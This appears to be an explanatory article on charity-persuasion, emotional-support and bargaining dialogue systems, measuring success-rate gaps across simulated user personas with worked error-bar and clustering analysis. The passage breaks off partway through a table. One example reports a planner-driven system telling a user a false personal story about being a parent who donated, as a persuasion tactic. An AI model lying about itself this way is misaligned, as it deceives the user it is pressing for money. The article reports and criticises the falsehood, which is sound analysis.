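# Performance gaps of persuasive and supportive dialogue systems across user personas, and whether they are unfair

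## What are persuasive and supportive dialogue systems, and what is a user persona?

A persuasive dialogue system is an AI system that converses with people to get them to do or accept something, such as making a donation or agreeing to a price. A supportive dialogue system converses to ease a user's distress or help with a personal problem. For both kinds of system, the developer sets a goal in advance and counts each conversation as a success or a failure against it, whereas an ordinary assistant waits for users to say what they want.

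Suppose such a system asks two people, one well-off and one short of money, to donate to Save the Children, an international charity. In *Simulating Before Planning*, He, Liao and colleagues (2025) ran conversations of this kind with language models playing the users. With the first two systems they tested, well-off users agreed somewhat more often, and the gaps between some other kinds of user were much larger. The lower success rate with poorer users may not be a fault, because a person with little money may be right to refuse, and persuading them would then not be in their interest. Whether a gap is a fault depends largely on who benefits when the system succeeds, which varies by task.

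### The three standard tasks

Most of the research uses three tasks. Each began as a set of conversations between two people, and an AI system later took over one of the roles.

The charity persuasion task comes from the PersuasionForGood dataset. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) built it for *Persuasion for Good* by pairing workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and randomly making one of each pair the persuader. The persuader tried to get the other person, the persuadee, to donate part of their pay for the task to Save the Children. After at least ten turns of talk, both privately entered an amount to donate, up to their whole payment. The team collected 1,017 conversations and labelled 300 of them with ten persuasion strategies. Seven are appeals: logic, emotion, the charity's credibility, the persuader's own example, a personal story, practical information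 about donating, and "foot in the door", which means asking for a little first and more later. The other three are questions about whether the persuadee knows the charity, what they think of it, and whether they have given before. In the AI version, the system is the persuader. When it succeeds, the charity and the children it helps gain at the user's expense, though the user may be glad to have given.

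In emotional support, by contrast, the user is supposed to be the one who benefits. *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) describes a help-seeker who arrives with a negative emotion, rated from 1 to 5 for intensity, and an underlying problem. The supporter knows none of this at the start and has to identify the problem, comfort the person and suggest something to do about the problem. The conversation is effective if the intensity has fallen by the end. The paper models this on support between friends or peers, which it distinguishes from professional counselling. Its dataset, ESConv, labels each supporter message with one of eight strategies: asking a question, restating what the person said, reflecting feelings, self-disclosure, reassurance, suggestions, information, and a catch-all "others".

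Only 425 of 5,449 applicants passed the training for supporters, and the original ESConv paper kept 1,053 conversations, though some later work uses a version with 1,300. Average distress dropped from 4.04 to 2.14, partly because the quality filter favoured conversations in which distress had fallen by at least a point. ESConv has since become a common reference point. *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), a review of emotional support systems, counted 330 citations of it by June 2025.

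The two sides' interests clash most directly in price bargaining. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the CraigslistBargain dataset, 6,682 conversations in which crowdworkers haggled over real listings from Craigslist, a classified-advertising site. Both sides saw the listing price, and the buyer also got a private target of 50, 70 or 90 per cent of that price. In one example, a seller lists a ten-year-old television at \$275, the buyer's target is \$192, and they settle on \$225 with free delivery.

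The paper scores such a deal with a straight line. At price $p$, with buyer's target $b$, listing price $l$ and midpoint $m = (b+l)/2$,

$$u_{\text{buyer}} = \frac{m-p}{m-b}, \qquad u_{\text{seller}} = -u_{\text{buyer}}.$$

For the television, $m$ is \$233.50, so the buyer scores about 0.20 and the seller about −0.20. The seller loses every dollar the buyer saves, and the free delivery doesn't affect either score. Both may still prefer a deal to no deal, and the paper's training reward is −1 when the talks fail.

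In more recent tests, the system plays the buyer and the user plays the seller. Researchers usually report the sale-to-list ratio for these tests, which is 0 if the buyer pays the seller's target price and 1 if the buyer pays their own target price. For the television deal, the ratio is $(225-275)/(192-275) \approx 0.60$. $u_{\text{buyer}}$ is twice this ratio minus one. A higher ratio means a lower price, which is worse for the user as the seller.

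Deng, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting and Evaluating Large Language Models for Proactive Dialogues*, call a conversation "non-collaborative" when the system and the user do not share a goal but the system works strategically towards a consensus. Charity persuasion and bargaining fit that description, but emotional support does not. A higher success rate with one group of users therefore means more help for that group in emotional support, but in bargaining it can mean that the group sold on terms that favoured the system. In charity persuasion, it means that more of the group agreed to donate money, which a well-off person may hardly miss but someone short of money may need.

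### How a planner-based system works

Language models do not bargain well by default. Deng, Liao and colleagues found that the models they tested failed to make strategic decisions and tended to give in to the other side. A common remedy is a strategy planner, a component that picks the next conversational move before the language model writes anything. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents*, set out the cycle most clearly:

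1. The planner reads the conversation so far.
2. It picks one strategy from a fixed list. The usual lists have ten entries for charity, eight for support and eleven for bargaining.
3. The program turns that choice into a written instruction (for an emotional appeal, roughly "elicit specific emotions to influence the persuadee"), and a language model writes a reply that follows it.
4. The user answers.
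5. Another language model, the critic, scores how close the conversation has come to its goal. If the goal is still open and turns remain, the cycle starts again.

The fifth step happens only during training and testing. Once the system is in use, the planner runs without the critic and relies on what it learned earlier.

It learns in two stages. First it imitates the strategy labels in the human conversations. Then it practises on simulated users and shifts towards strategies that earn more reward. Formally, with $s_t$ the conversation up to turn $t$, $a_t$ the strategy chosen and $r$ the reward, the aim is the policy

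$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t, a_t),$$

where the maximum is over the reward expected across practice conversations. The critic's score supplies the reward at the end, and every turn that leaves the conversation unfinished costs a small penalty, for instance 0.1. Nothing in this formula refers to who the user is. A planner that does very well with easy users and badly with stubborn ones can earn the same total as a planner that does moderately well with both.

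Four planners recur in the research on persona gaps:

- **ProCoT** (proactive chain-of-thought), from Deng, Liao and colleagues, is a prompt with no training behind it. It tells the language model to reason about progress towards the goal, choose a strategy and then reply.
- **PPDPP**, the plug-and-play planner of Deng, Zhang and colleagues, is a small trained model that steers a much larger one through the cycle above.
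- **TRIP**, which Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Strength Lies in Differences!*, adds a language model's guess at what the user wants and will do next. Its planner trains against 40 simulated users with different personas.
- **UDP** (user-tailored dialogue policy planning), from He, Liao and colleagues, estimates the user's persona as the conversation goes on and predicts the reaction to each possible strategy before choosing one.

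Zhang and colleagues give an example of the difference. A simulated user turns down the charity request, first because other people are richer and then because it has its own children to support. PPDPP responds both times with a credibility appeal, describing the charity's work and its transparency. TRIP first asks how much the user spends each day on extras like coffee, then tells a personal story as a parent who has given \$100. The story is false, since a language model has no children and has donated nothing. The strategy list came from human persuaders, who could tell such a story truthfully.

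### Self-play testing

Testing these systems on people is slow and expensive, so most studies use self-play, in which one language model acts as the system, a second as the simulated user, and a third as the critic. Deng, Zhang and colleagues used this setup for training and evaluation, and later studies adapted it.

In the version of He, Liao and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini plays both the system and the user, and GPT-3.5-turbo is the critic. Both models are now old. After each turn, the critic answers a multiple-choice question. For charity, the question is whether the persuadee has agreed to donate, and the possible answers have fixed values of −1 for "refused", −0.5 for "neutral", 0.1 for "positive" and 1 for "agree". The critic answers ten times, with some randomness, and the program takes the average. If the average is above 0.6, the conversation ends as a success. For example, six answers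 of "agree" and four of "positive" average 0.64, which is a success, but five of each average 0.55, so the conversation continues. A conversation that reaches ten turns without passing 0.6 is a failure. The success rate is the share of conversations that succeed.

For emotional support, the critic answers "worse" (−1), "same" (−0.5), "better" (0.1), "accepted" (1) or "solved" (1). This standard is stricter than ESConv's original one, by which Liu and colleagues would call a conversation effective as soon as the person's distress had fallen. If the critic picks "better" ten times out of ten, the average is 0.1 and the conversation can still end as a failure.

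Zhang and colleagues judge success differently. In bargaining, they use a critic to determine whether the two sides have reached a deal. In the charity task, the program asks the simulated user after every turn whether it would be interested in donating, so the model that plays the user also determines the outcome. In both studies, success in the charity task means only that a language model says it is willing to donate, and no payment is made, whereas the human participants in Wang and colleagues' study had to type in an amount from their own earnings.

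### Persona attributes and their sources

Early self-play tests gave every simulated user the same instructions. He, Liao and colleagues point out that this produces a rather neutral character, close to the language model's default personality. To get more variety, researchers usually add a user persona, a short description of a kind of user, to the simulated user's instructions. All users who share one attribute, such as low income, form a persona group. Real people can be grouped the same way if a survey has measured the attribute.

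Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 write 300 persona descriptions, each combining one personality trait with one decision style, which gives 20 types. Their example is a 28-year-old female software developer who is curious, likes to try new things and weighs all the available information before choosing. They also gave each simulated user a set of ways to resist, such as doubting the charity, pleading hardship or stalling. He, Liao and colleagues chose attributes to suit each task. Their charity personas vary in income (well-off or financially tight), attitude (compassionate or rejective), decision type (rational or emotional) and whether they are easy or hard to persuade, which gives 16 types. Their support personas vary in extraversion, openness and neuroticism, which gives eight types.

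In these tests, the income labels "well-off" and "financially tight" aren't tied to any amount of money, so their meaning depends on how the language model interprets them.

The personality traits have a much longer history and come from the Big Five, the most widely used model of personality in psychology. Openness covers curiosity and willingness to entertain new ideas, conscientiousness covers self-control and diligence, and extraversion covers energy and sociability. Agreeableness covers kindness and cooperation, and neuroticism covers a tendency towards anxiety and low mood. In *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits*, Goldberg traces the model to the lexical hypothesis, the idea that the personality differences people care about end up as words in their language. Researchers looked for words that tend to describe the same people, and repeatedly found five broad clusters.

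On a questionnaire, everyone gets a continuous score for each of the five traits. The simulated personas simplify this. Zhang and colleagues give each user a single prominent trait, so their "agreeableness" and "neuroticism" groups represent different traits rather than opposite ends of one. He, Liao and colleagues do use opposite ends, but they call the calm end of neuroticism "rational", which is also their name for a decision type in the charity task.

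Decision styles are messier. Zhang and colleagues use four: directive, analytical, conceptual and behavioral. They credit these to a 1995 questionnaire by Scott and Bruce, but that questionnaire has five other styles (rational, intuitive, dependent, avoidant and spontaneous). The four belong to the Decision Style Inventory of Alan Rowe and co-workers, as Berisha, Pula and Krasniqi, in *Convergent validity of two decision making style measures*, set out. Rowe's scheme crosses two questions, how much ambiguity a person tolerates and whether the person attends more to tasks or to people:

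| | Attends to tasks | Attends to people |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerates little ambiguity | directive | behavioral |
| Tolerates much ambiguity | analytical | conceptual |

The pair "rational" and "emotional" comes from He, Liao and colleagues themselves. The closest pair in a tested scale is "rational" and "intuitive", which Hamilton, Shih and Mohammed measured with a ten-item questionnaire in *The Development and Validation of the Rational and Intuitive Decision Styles Scale* (2016). Wang and colleagues took their four decision-style questions for human participants from that work. Intuitive is not quite the same as emotional, because a person can follow a hunch without being upset or moved.

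These differences in wording matter when comparing studies. Berisha and colleagues gave both Rowe's inventory and Scott and Bruce's questionnaire to 152 management students and found that the two correlated too weakly to count as measures of the same thing. A gap between "analytical" and "behavioral" users in one study is therefore poor evidence about "rational" and "emotional" users in another, even though Rowe groups the directive and analytical styles into a broader "rational" pattern.

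## How is a gap between persona groups measured, and which measured gaps exceed chance?

The public datasets for the three standard tasks are little help in finding persona gaps. *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026), a planner paper that uses all three, does not test demographic fairness because the datasets lack a consistent set of demographic attributes. He, Liao and colleagues instead had a language model play users whose attributes were fixed in advance, and published the success rates for both groups on almost every attribute.

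### The personas and the conversations

The 16 charity personas appear about equally often, as do the eight support personas. The well-off group therefore contains about as many rejective users and hard-to-persuade users as the financially tight group, so a difference between the two can't come from an uneven mix of the other attributes.

GPT-3.5-turbo expanded each persona into profiles, fuller character descriptions for the simulated user to play. The team tested with 80 charity profiles, five per persona, but only eight support profiles, one per persona. They kept separate profiles for training, 400 for charity and 40 for support. In the self-play conversations, either ProCoT or PPDPP chose the system's strategies.

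The team also checked that the simulated users stayed in character. Three annotators read 80 charity conversations and 40 support conversations and judged whether the user's lines fitted the profile. In the charity task, the fit was 95.8 per cent for income, 100 per cent for attitude and 96.25 per cent for decision type. In the support task, it was 85 per cent for extraversion, 90.8 per cent for openness and 98.3 per cent for neuroticism. So the model followed the profiles it was given, but the annotators had no means of judging whether a real person who is short of money or introverted would talk that way.

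### From the critic's answers to a gap

Let $c_{ik}$ be the $k$-th of the critic's ten answers after the last turn of conversation $i$, and let $m$ turn an answer into its fixed value between −1 and 1. The final score of the conversation is

$$v_i = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} m(c_{ik}).$$

For a persona group $g$ with $n_g$ conversations, the success rate (SR) is the share of final scores above 0.6, and the soft success rate (SSR) is their average:

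$$\mathrm{SR}_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \mathbf{1}[v_i > 0.6], \qquad \mathrm{SSR}_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} v_i.$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The gap between two opposite groups $A$ and $B$ is the absolute difference,

$$|\Delta| = |\mathrm{SR}_A - \mathrm{SR}_B|,$$

or the same thing with SSR.

The bar of 0.6 and the soft rate (SSR) both come from an earlier paper with the same first author, *Simulation-Free Hierarchical Latent Policy Planning for Proactive Dialogues* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2024). They raised the bar from the 0.1 used for PPDPP to make the results more robust, and added SSR because they had noticed that SR varied a lot.

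Chance in the critic's answers would make SR vary. Suppose a simulated user is wavering, so that each of the critic's ten answers is equally likely to be "agree" or "positive". The critic then gives at least six "agree" answers, enough to pass, 38 per cent of the time. Because the conversation ends at the first pass, a user who wavers like this for three turns has about a 76 per cent chance of counting as a success without becoming any more willing, assuming the three scorings are independent.

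### The published gaps

These are the success rates, with the group named first in each pair on the left of the slash. ("Calm" stands for the low end of neuroticism.)

| Groups compared | ProCoT SR | Gap | PPDPP SR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Charity** | | | | |
| Well-off / financially tight | 0.625 / 0.525 | 0.100 | 0.600 / 0.575 | 0.025 |
| Compassionate / rejective | 0.775 / 0.375 | 0.400 | 0.825 / 0.350 | 0.475 |
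| Rational / emotional | 0.550 / 0.600 | 0.050 | 0.550 / 0.625 | 0.075 |
| Average gap | | 0.183 | | 0.192 |
| **Emotional support** | | | | |
| Open / conservative | 0.621 / 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.924 / 0.563 | 0.361 |
| Extravert / introvert | 0.727 / 0.250 | 0.477 | 0.879 / 0.609 | 0.270 |
| Calm / neurotic | 0.646 / 0.338 | 0.308 | 0.892 / 0.600 | 0.292 |
| Average gap | | 0.349 | | 0.308 |

He, Liao and colleagues summarise these results with two averages, each taken over three absolute gaps: 19.2 percentage points in charity and 34.9 in support. For each task they quote whichever of the two planners has the larger average, which is PPDPP in charity and ProCoT in support. ProCoT's average in charity is 18.3 points, and PPDPP's in support is 30.8.

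The gaps behind the charity average are very uneven, and attitude accounts for most of that average. Half of these users had instructions to be rejective, so some attitude gap was built in. The two attributes that don't directly describe willingness to give, income and decision type, have gaps between 0.025 and 0.100.

### Do the charity gaps exceed chance?

None of these gaps has error bars, which is normal for the field. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for evaluation statistics, points out that researchers have largely reported scores as if they were exact. But the published rates are enough to calculate the error bars.

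Every success rate on the charity task is a multiple of 1/40, which is consistent with a single run through the 80 test profiles, split 40/40 on every attribute. ProCoT succeeded with 25 of the 40 well-off users and 21 of the 40 financially tight ones. PPDPP succeeded with 24 and 23, so its income gap is a difference of one conversation.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for comparing the scores of two models, and it works just as well for one system with two groups of users. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in the gap, is

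$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n_B}},$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two success rates. For ProCoT and income this is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.625 \times 0.375}{40} + \frac{0.525 \times 0.475}{40}} \approx 0.110.$$

The gap of 0.100 is smaller than its standard error. The 95 per cent interval (the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) runs from −0.12 to 0.32.

This formula relies on the bell-curve approximation, which can be inaccurate in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations and found that such intervals are too narrow. With 100 test items, a nominal 95 per cent interval contained the true value only 92.5 per cent of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older method that works better with few items. Combining two Wilson intervals gives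 a range of −0.11 to 0.30 for the same gap, so the choice hardly matters here.

A second problem makes the small gaps look more solid than they are. Suppose income made no difference at all. Over many repeats of the test, well-off users would come out ahead about half the time and behind the other half, and the signed differences would average zero. Absolute differences can't cancel like that. With no true gap, their expected size is

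$$\mathrm{E}|\Delta| = \mathrm{SE}\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80 \times 0.11 \approx 0.09.$$

Even if there were no real gap between income groups, a test of this size would show a gap of about nine points on average, and one of ten points or more roughly 43 per cent of the time.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prove that the average absolute deviation between groups has this upward bias, and show by simulation that other common summaries, such as the difference between the best and worst groups, have it too. They also trained a classifier to predict from census records whether a person earned more than \$50,000, and compared how often it correctly identified high earners in different racial and age groups. The uncorrected measure indicated clear disparities by race and age, but after correction the intervals included zero.

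Their basic correction takes the observed variation and subtracts the variation that sampling alone would produce. With only two groups, it replaces $\Delta^2$ with $\Delta^2 - \mathrm{SE}^2$, or with zero if that is negative. The last column of this table gives the square root of the result.

| Attribute and planner | Successes out of 40 | Gap | SE | 95% interval | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
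| Income, ProCoT | 25 and 21 | 0.100 | 0.110 | −0.12 to 0.32 | 0 |
| Income, PPDPP | 24 and 23 | 0.025 | 0.110 | −0.19 to 0.24 | 0 |
| Attitude, ProCoT | 31 and 15 | 0.400 | 0.101 | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Attitude, PPDPP | 33 and 14 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.29 to 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Decision type, ProCoT | 24 and 22 | 0.050 | 0.110 | −0.17 to 0.27 | 0 |
| Decision type, PPDPP | 25 and 22 | 0.075 | 0.110 | −0.14 to 0.29 | 0 |

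(For decision type, the first number is for emotional users.)

The gap between compassionate and rejective users is four to five standard errors wide and passes any reasonable test, but the other four gaps do not. ProCoT's published average gap of 0.183 is about what one would expect if attitude were the only attribute that mattered. Averaging its attitude gap of 0.400 with the gaps for two attributes that have no true effect, each showing the expected 0.09 of noise, gives 0.19.

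The ordinary formula slightly overstates the standard error of the income gap. It includes variation from one income group having more compassionate users than the other by chance, but each group contains exactly 20 compassionate and 20 rejective users. Removing that variation lowers the standard error for ProCoT from 0.110 to about 0.101. Accounting for the split between easy and hard users would lower it a little further, but He, Liao and colleagues give no separate rates for those users. The income gap would still be only about one standard error.

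The test is too small to show whether income makes a difference. The interval for ProCoT extends to 0.32, so these conversations are compatible with a true gap of 30 points in favour of well-off users, or of ten points the other way. Miller recommends calculating in advance how many items a test needs. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of ten points would require about 380 conversations per group, nearly ten times as many as were run. For a true gap of 2.5 points, it would require about 6,000.

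### The same planner with a different success rate

PPDPP's charity results show more directly how unstable these numbers are. In the persona comparison, it succeeded in 47 of 80 charity conversations, a rate of 0.59. In the same paper's main results, which He, Liao and colleagues averaged over five runs, its charity rate is 0.463, or 37 successes per run. They describe the two set-ups as similar and don't comment on the difference.

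Chance could only just explain the difference. If all the conversations were independent, a difference this large would appear by chance about one time in 25. PPDPP is a trained planner, so the difference could also come from a different training run. ProCoT, which needs no training, changed much less, from 0.575 to 0.543. As a result, PPDPP is marginally ahead of ProCoT in the persona comparison but clearly behind it in the main results.

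An unexplained shift of ten conversations in 80 is far larger than the one-conversation gap between PPDPP's income groups. It casts less doubt on the attitude gap, which is 19 conversations and is similar for ProCoT. But both planners were tested on the same 80 profiles, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate tests would be.

### Why the soft success rate shows a wider income gap

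The soft success rates from the same conversations are as follows.

| Groups compared | ProCoT SSR | Gap | PPDPP SSR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Charity** | | | | |
| Well-off / financially tight | 0.490 / 0.303 | 0.187 | 0.441 / 0.323 | 0.118 |
| Compassionate / rejective | 0.673 / 0.120 | 0.553 | 0.685 / 0.079 | 0.606 |
| Rational / emotional | 0.362 / 0.431 | 0.069 | 0.348 / 0.416 | 0.068 |
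| Average gap | | 0.270 | | 0.264 |
| **Emotional support** | | | | |
| Open / conservative | 0.554 / 0.228 | 0.326 | 0.851 / 0.550 | 0.301 |
| Extravert / introvert | 0.655 / 0.123 | 0.532 | 0.805 / 0.598 | 0.207 |
| Calm / neurotic | 0.599 / 0.188 | 0.411 | 0.827 / 0.579 | 0.248 |
| Average gap | | 0.423 | | 0.252 |

The income gap is wider on SSR than on SR, at 0.187 against 0.100 for ProCoT and 0.118 against 0.025 for PPDPP. Part of this difference comes from the scales. SR runs from 0 to 1 and SSR from −1 to 1, so moving a conversation from failure to success usually changes SSR more than SR. The attitude gap is 1.3 to 1.4 times as wide on SSR as on SR. The income gap is 1.9 times as wide with ProCoT and nearly five times as wide with PPDPP, which is too large a difference to come from scale alone.

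The rest must come from how the conversations ended within each category. A group's SSR is a mixture of the average score $a$ of its successes and the average score $b$ of its failures:

$$\mathrm{SSR} = \mathrm{SR}\cdot a + (1-\mathrm{SR})\cdot b.$$

The paper doesn't report the average score for successes or for failures, but successes must score between 0.6 and 1. If successes averaged 0.9 in both groups, ProCoT's failures would have averaged −0.19 with well-off users and −0.36 with financially tight ones, and PPDPP's would have averaged −0.25 and −0.46. In that case, the two groups agreed to donate about equally often, but the financially tight users who refused did so more firmly. Alternatively, the financially tight users who agreed may have been more hesitant, with scores only just high enough to count as successes. The critic may also have scored "I can't afford it" as a firmer refusal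 than "I'd rather not", regardless of how willing the user was.

The income difference isn't established, but it deserves a larger test because SSR uses more of the information in each conversation than a yes-or-no count does, and both planners show the gap in the same direction. With the same assumed score for successes, the standard error of ProCoT's SSR gap would be at least 0.13 by the ordinary formula, so the gap of 0.187 is less than 1.5 standard errors.

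In emotional support, PPDPP's soft gaps are narrower than its success gaps. If its successes again averaged 0.9, its failures with conservative, introverted and neurotic users averaged about 0.1, the value assigned to "better". Many of the users whom PPDPP failed to help by the paper's standard may therefore have finished the conversation feeling somewhat better, without having accepted a suggestion or solved the problem. On the same assumption, ProCoT's failures with introverts averaged about −0.14, so more of them ended with no improvement than PPDPP's did.

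### Eight profiles behind the support gaps

At first, the support gaps look much less likely than the income gap to be due to chance. The published success rates fit only one set of group sizes: 66 open and 64 conservative users, 66 extraverts and 64 introverts, and 65 users in each neuroticism group. Each split totals 130 conversations, which matches the number of test cases in the version of ESConv that Deng, Zhang and colleagues used. Each split also gives the same total number of successes, 64 for ProCoT and 97 for PPDPP. The usual formula gives standard errors of 0.07 to 0.085 for the six gaps, which are between 3.1 and 6.2 standard errors wide.

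But the formula is for independent conversations, and these 130 came from eight profiles with 16 or 17 conversations each. Conversations with the same profile share its quirks. For example, GPT-3.5-turbo may have given the one open, introverted, neurotic user a job or manner of speaking that makes the user easy to console, which would then count 16 times towards the rate for introverts. More conversations with the same eight profiles would measure those characters more precisely but add no information about introverts in general.

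Statisticians call this clustering and measure its cost with the design effect,

$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of conversations per profile and $\rho$ measures how alike conversations with the same profile are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (all with the same outcome). The true standard error is the ordinary one multiplied by the square root of the design effect. With $m = 16$ and $\rho = 0.1$, it grows by a factor of 1.6, and the smallest support gap drops from 3.1 standard errors to about 2.0.

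No one has published $\rho$ for these profiles, and it varies widely across other tests. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured it for two benchmarks. It was about 0.03 for coding tasks from the same software repository and about 0.74 for maths problems made from the same template with different names and numbers. All six support gaps would remain larger than two standard errors if $\rho$ were 0.03 for these profiles, but none would if it were 0.74.

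The published rates show that PPDPP's failures were unevenly spread across the eight user profiles. PPDPP failed in 33 of the 130 support conversations. Of those failures, 28 were with conservative users, 25 with introverts and 26 with neurotic users, which adds up to 79. If no failure had involved a user with all three traits, each failure would have been counted at most twice, and the sum could have been at most 66. So at least 13 failures must have involved users who were conservative, introverted and neurotic, and only one profile combined all three traits. If the conversations were spread evenly, that profile had about 16 of them, and PPDPP failed in at least 13.

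That one character, whose description was written by GPT-3.5-turbo, accounts for much of all three PPDPP gaps. Without it, the gap between extraverts and introverts would shrink from 0.27 to between 0.07 and 0.13, the openness gap from 0.36 to between 0.17 and 0.24, and the neuroticism gap from 0.29 to between 0.10 and 0.16. Dropping it does unbalance the groups, because it removes the introvert with the most difficult combination of other traits and keeps every extravert. ProCoT's counts don't imply that its failures were concentrated in one character, so they may have been spread more evenly.

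A simple test that treats each profile as one observation gives a similar result. Eight profiles can be divided into two halves of four in 35 ways. By chance, a given split, such as the one by openness, would produce the widest gap one time in 35, or about 3 per cent of the time. It would rank in the top two about 6 per cent of the time, so for each planner, at most one of the three attributes can pass the usual 5 per cent threshold. A model that first removed the effects of the other two attributes would be more sensitive, but it would need a success rate for each profile, and the published rates are by attribute only.

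The systems almost certainly did much better with some of the eight characters than with others. If the failure rate were one in four for every character, 13 failures in 16 conversations would be very unlikely. There is weaker evidence that openness, extraversion and neuroticism are each responsible for a gap of the published size.

The usual way to account for grouping is to compute clustered standard errors, which Miller found can be three times the ordinary ones on a reading test with several questions per passage. With very few clusters, however, this correction is unreliable because the data contain too little information about how much clusters differ. When Qiu drew 40 coding tasks from just two repositories, a 95 per cent interval based on resampling whole repositories contained the true score only 53 per cent of the time. Qiu did better by estimating $\rho$ from separate earlier results.

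The most direct solution for the support test is to use more profiles per persona. He, Liao and colleagues already had 40 support profiles for training, five per persona. The same 130 test conversations could have covered another 40 profiles, also five per persona, with about three conversations each. At $\rho = 0.1$, this would inflate the standard error by a factor of about 1.1 instead of 1.6.

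## Do other tests with simulated users find gaps?

Other tests also find gaps, but their results differ on which users do worst. Before He, Liao and colleagues ran their comparison, Zhang and colleagues had found wide gaps with PPDPP. They tested PPDPP and a plain language model with no strategy planner on their 300 simulated users, grouped by trait and by decision style. The table shows success rates for both systems and the sale-to-list ratio for PPDPP's bargaining. The plain model's success rates are PPDPP's rates minus the published gains.

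| Persona | Charity, plain | Charity, PPDPP | Bargaining, plain | Bargaining, PPDPP | Sale-to-list ratio, PPDPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Extraversion | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| Agreeableness | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Neuroticism | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
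| Behavioral | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| Conceptual | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Analytical | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Directive | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.18 |

The widest of these gaps are too wide to be explained by chance. If the 300 users were evenly divided, each trait group had 60 users and each style group had 75. The charity gap between openness and neuroticism is then about 4.5 standard errors, and the gap between behavioral and directive users is about six. Clustering is also less of a concern with 300 separate descriptions than with the eight support profiles.

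PPDPP persuaded about half of the users with people-oriented decision styles (behavioral and conceptual) and about one in seven of those with task-oriented styles (analytical and directive). Tolerance for ambiguity, the other dimension in Rowe's scheme, made almost no difference.

### The planner helped some users' success rates far more than others

Comparing PPDPP with the plain model gives the planner's added effect, which is how much more often a group reaches the outcome with the planner than without it. In the charity task, the added effect was 0.37 for behavioral users, 0.34 for openness and only 0.02 for neuroticism, and with directive users PPDPP did slightly worse than the plain model. PPDPP was more persuasive but also had wider gaps, with the difference between openness and neuroticism growing from 0.03 under the plain model to 0.35 under PPDPP.

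Part of that growth could be a floor effect. The plain model persuaded only 9 per cent of users, and when nearly everyone refuses, no large gap can appear. Some users may already have been easier to persuade, but the plain model was too weak to reveal it. In bargaining, however, the plain model closed 44 per cent of deals, so there was no such floor, and the gap between openness and neuroticism still grew from 0.20 to 0.45.

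The bargaining results also contain a second gap, in sale prices, which the success rates alone don't show. Zhang and colleagues count a failed negotiation as a sale-to-list ratio of zero, so dividing the ratio by the success rate gives the average for the deals that closed. This is about 0.45 for sellers with the openness trait and 0.70 for those with agreeableness. In one scenario, the seller of a road bike wants \$285 and the buyer wants to pay \$142. At those ratios, the seller with openness would get about \$221 and the agreeable seller about \$185. The agreeable sellers closed roughly half as many deals, and made larger concessions when they did.

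These exact rates don't carry over to other test set-ups. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *METRO*, tested PPDPP and a plain model again, alongside their own system, which extracts persuasion strategies from transcripts of human conversations. They used 200 simulated users from the same 20 combinations of trait and style. Their overall success rates look nothing like the earlier ones:

| | Charity, Zhang and colleagues | Charity, Yang and colleagues | Bargaining, Zhang and colleagues | Bargaining, Yang and colleagues |
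|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.093 | 0.620 | 0.444 | 0.185 |
| PPDPP | 0.323 | 0.730 | 0.586 | 0.250 |

The new users were much easier to persuade and much harder to bargain with, even though they had fewer turns (eight instead of ten). One possible reason is that Yang and colleagues had a language model infer the personas from what human persuadees and sellers had written, while GPT-4 invented the earlier ones. METRO itself reached 0.780 in charity and 0.575 in bargaining. Because the overall rates are this sensitive to the set-up, a result such as "12 per cent of neurotic users donate" applies only to the particular set of characters tested. The order of the groups may be more stable than the rates, but that needs to be tested separately.

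### Recent assistants and what users disclose

The best evidence about current models comes from tests of general assistance rather than persuasion. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li et al., October 2026) tested 20 recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on the same tasks with different simulated users. The 806 tasks cover health consultations, coding, mathematics tutoring, financial advice, customer service and travel planning. In these tasks, the user wants help, and the assistant has no goal that the user might want to resist.

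The design fixes several weaknesses of the earlier tests. Each simulated user follows a card that lists traits and needs, which the assistant never sees. Except in mathematics, all users with a given task share the same opening message and first assistant reply, so their conversations differ only after that. A neutral user without a card serves as a baseline. GPT-6 Luna plays most of the users and does most of the grading.

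In the health tasks, the assistant plays a doctor who questions a patient or caregiver about one of 200 cases. The medical facts stay the same for every persona. The task score measures how many of the points a doctor should ask about came up in the conversation. A separate score measures how many of the patient's facts came out. These are the averages over the 20 models, on a scale of 0 to 100:

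| Simulated user | Task score | Facts disclosed | Needs met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, proactive, trusting | 58.05 | 67.55 | 94.97 |
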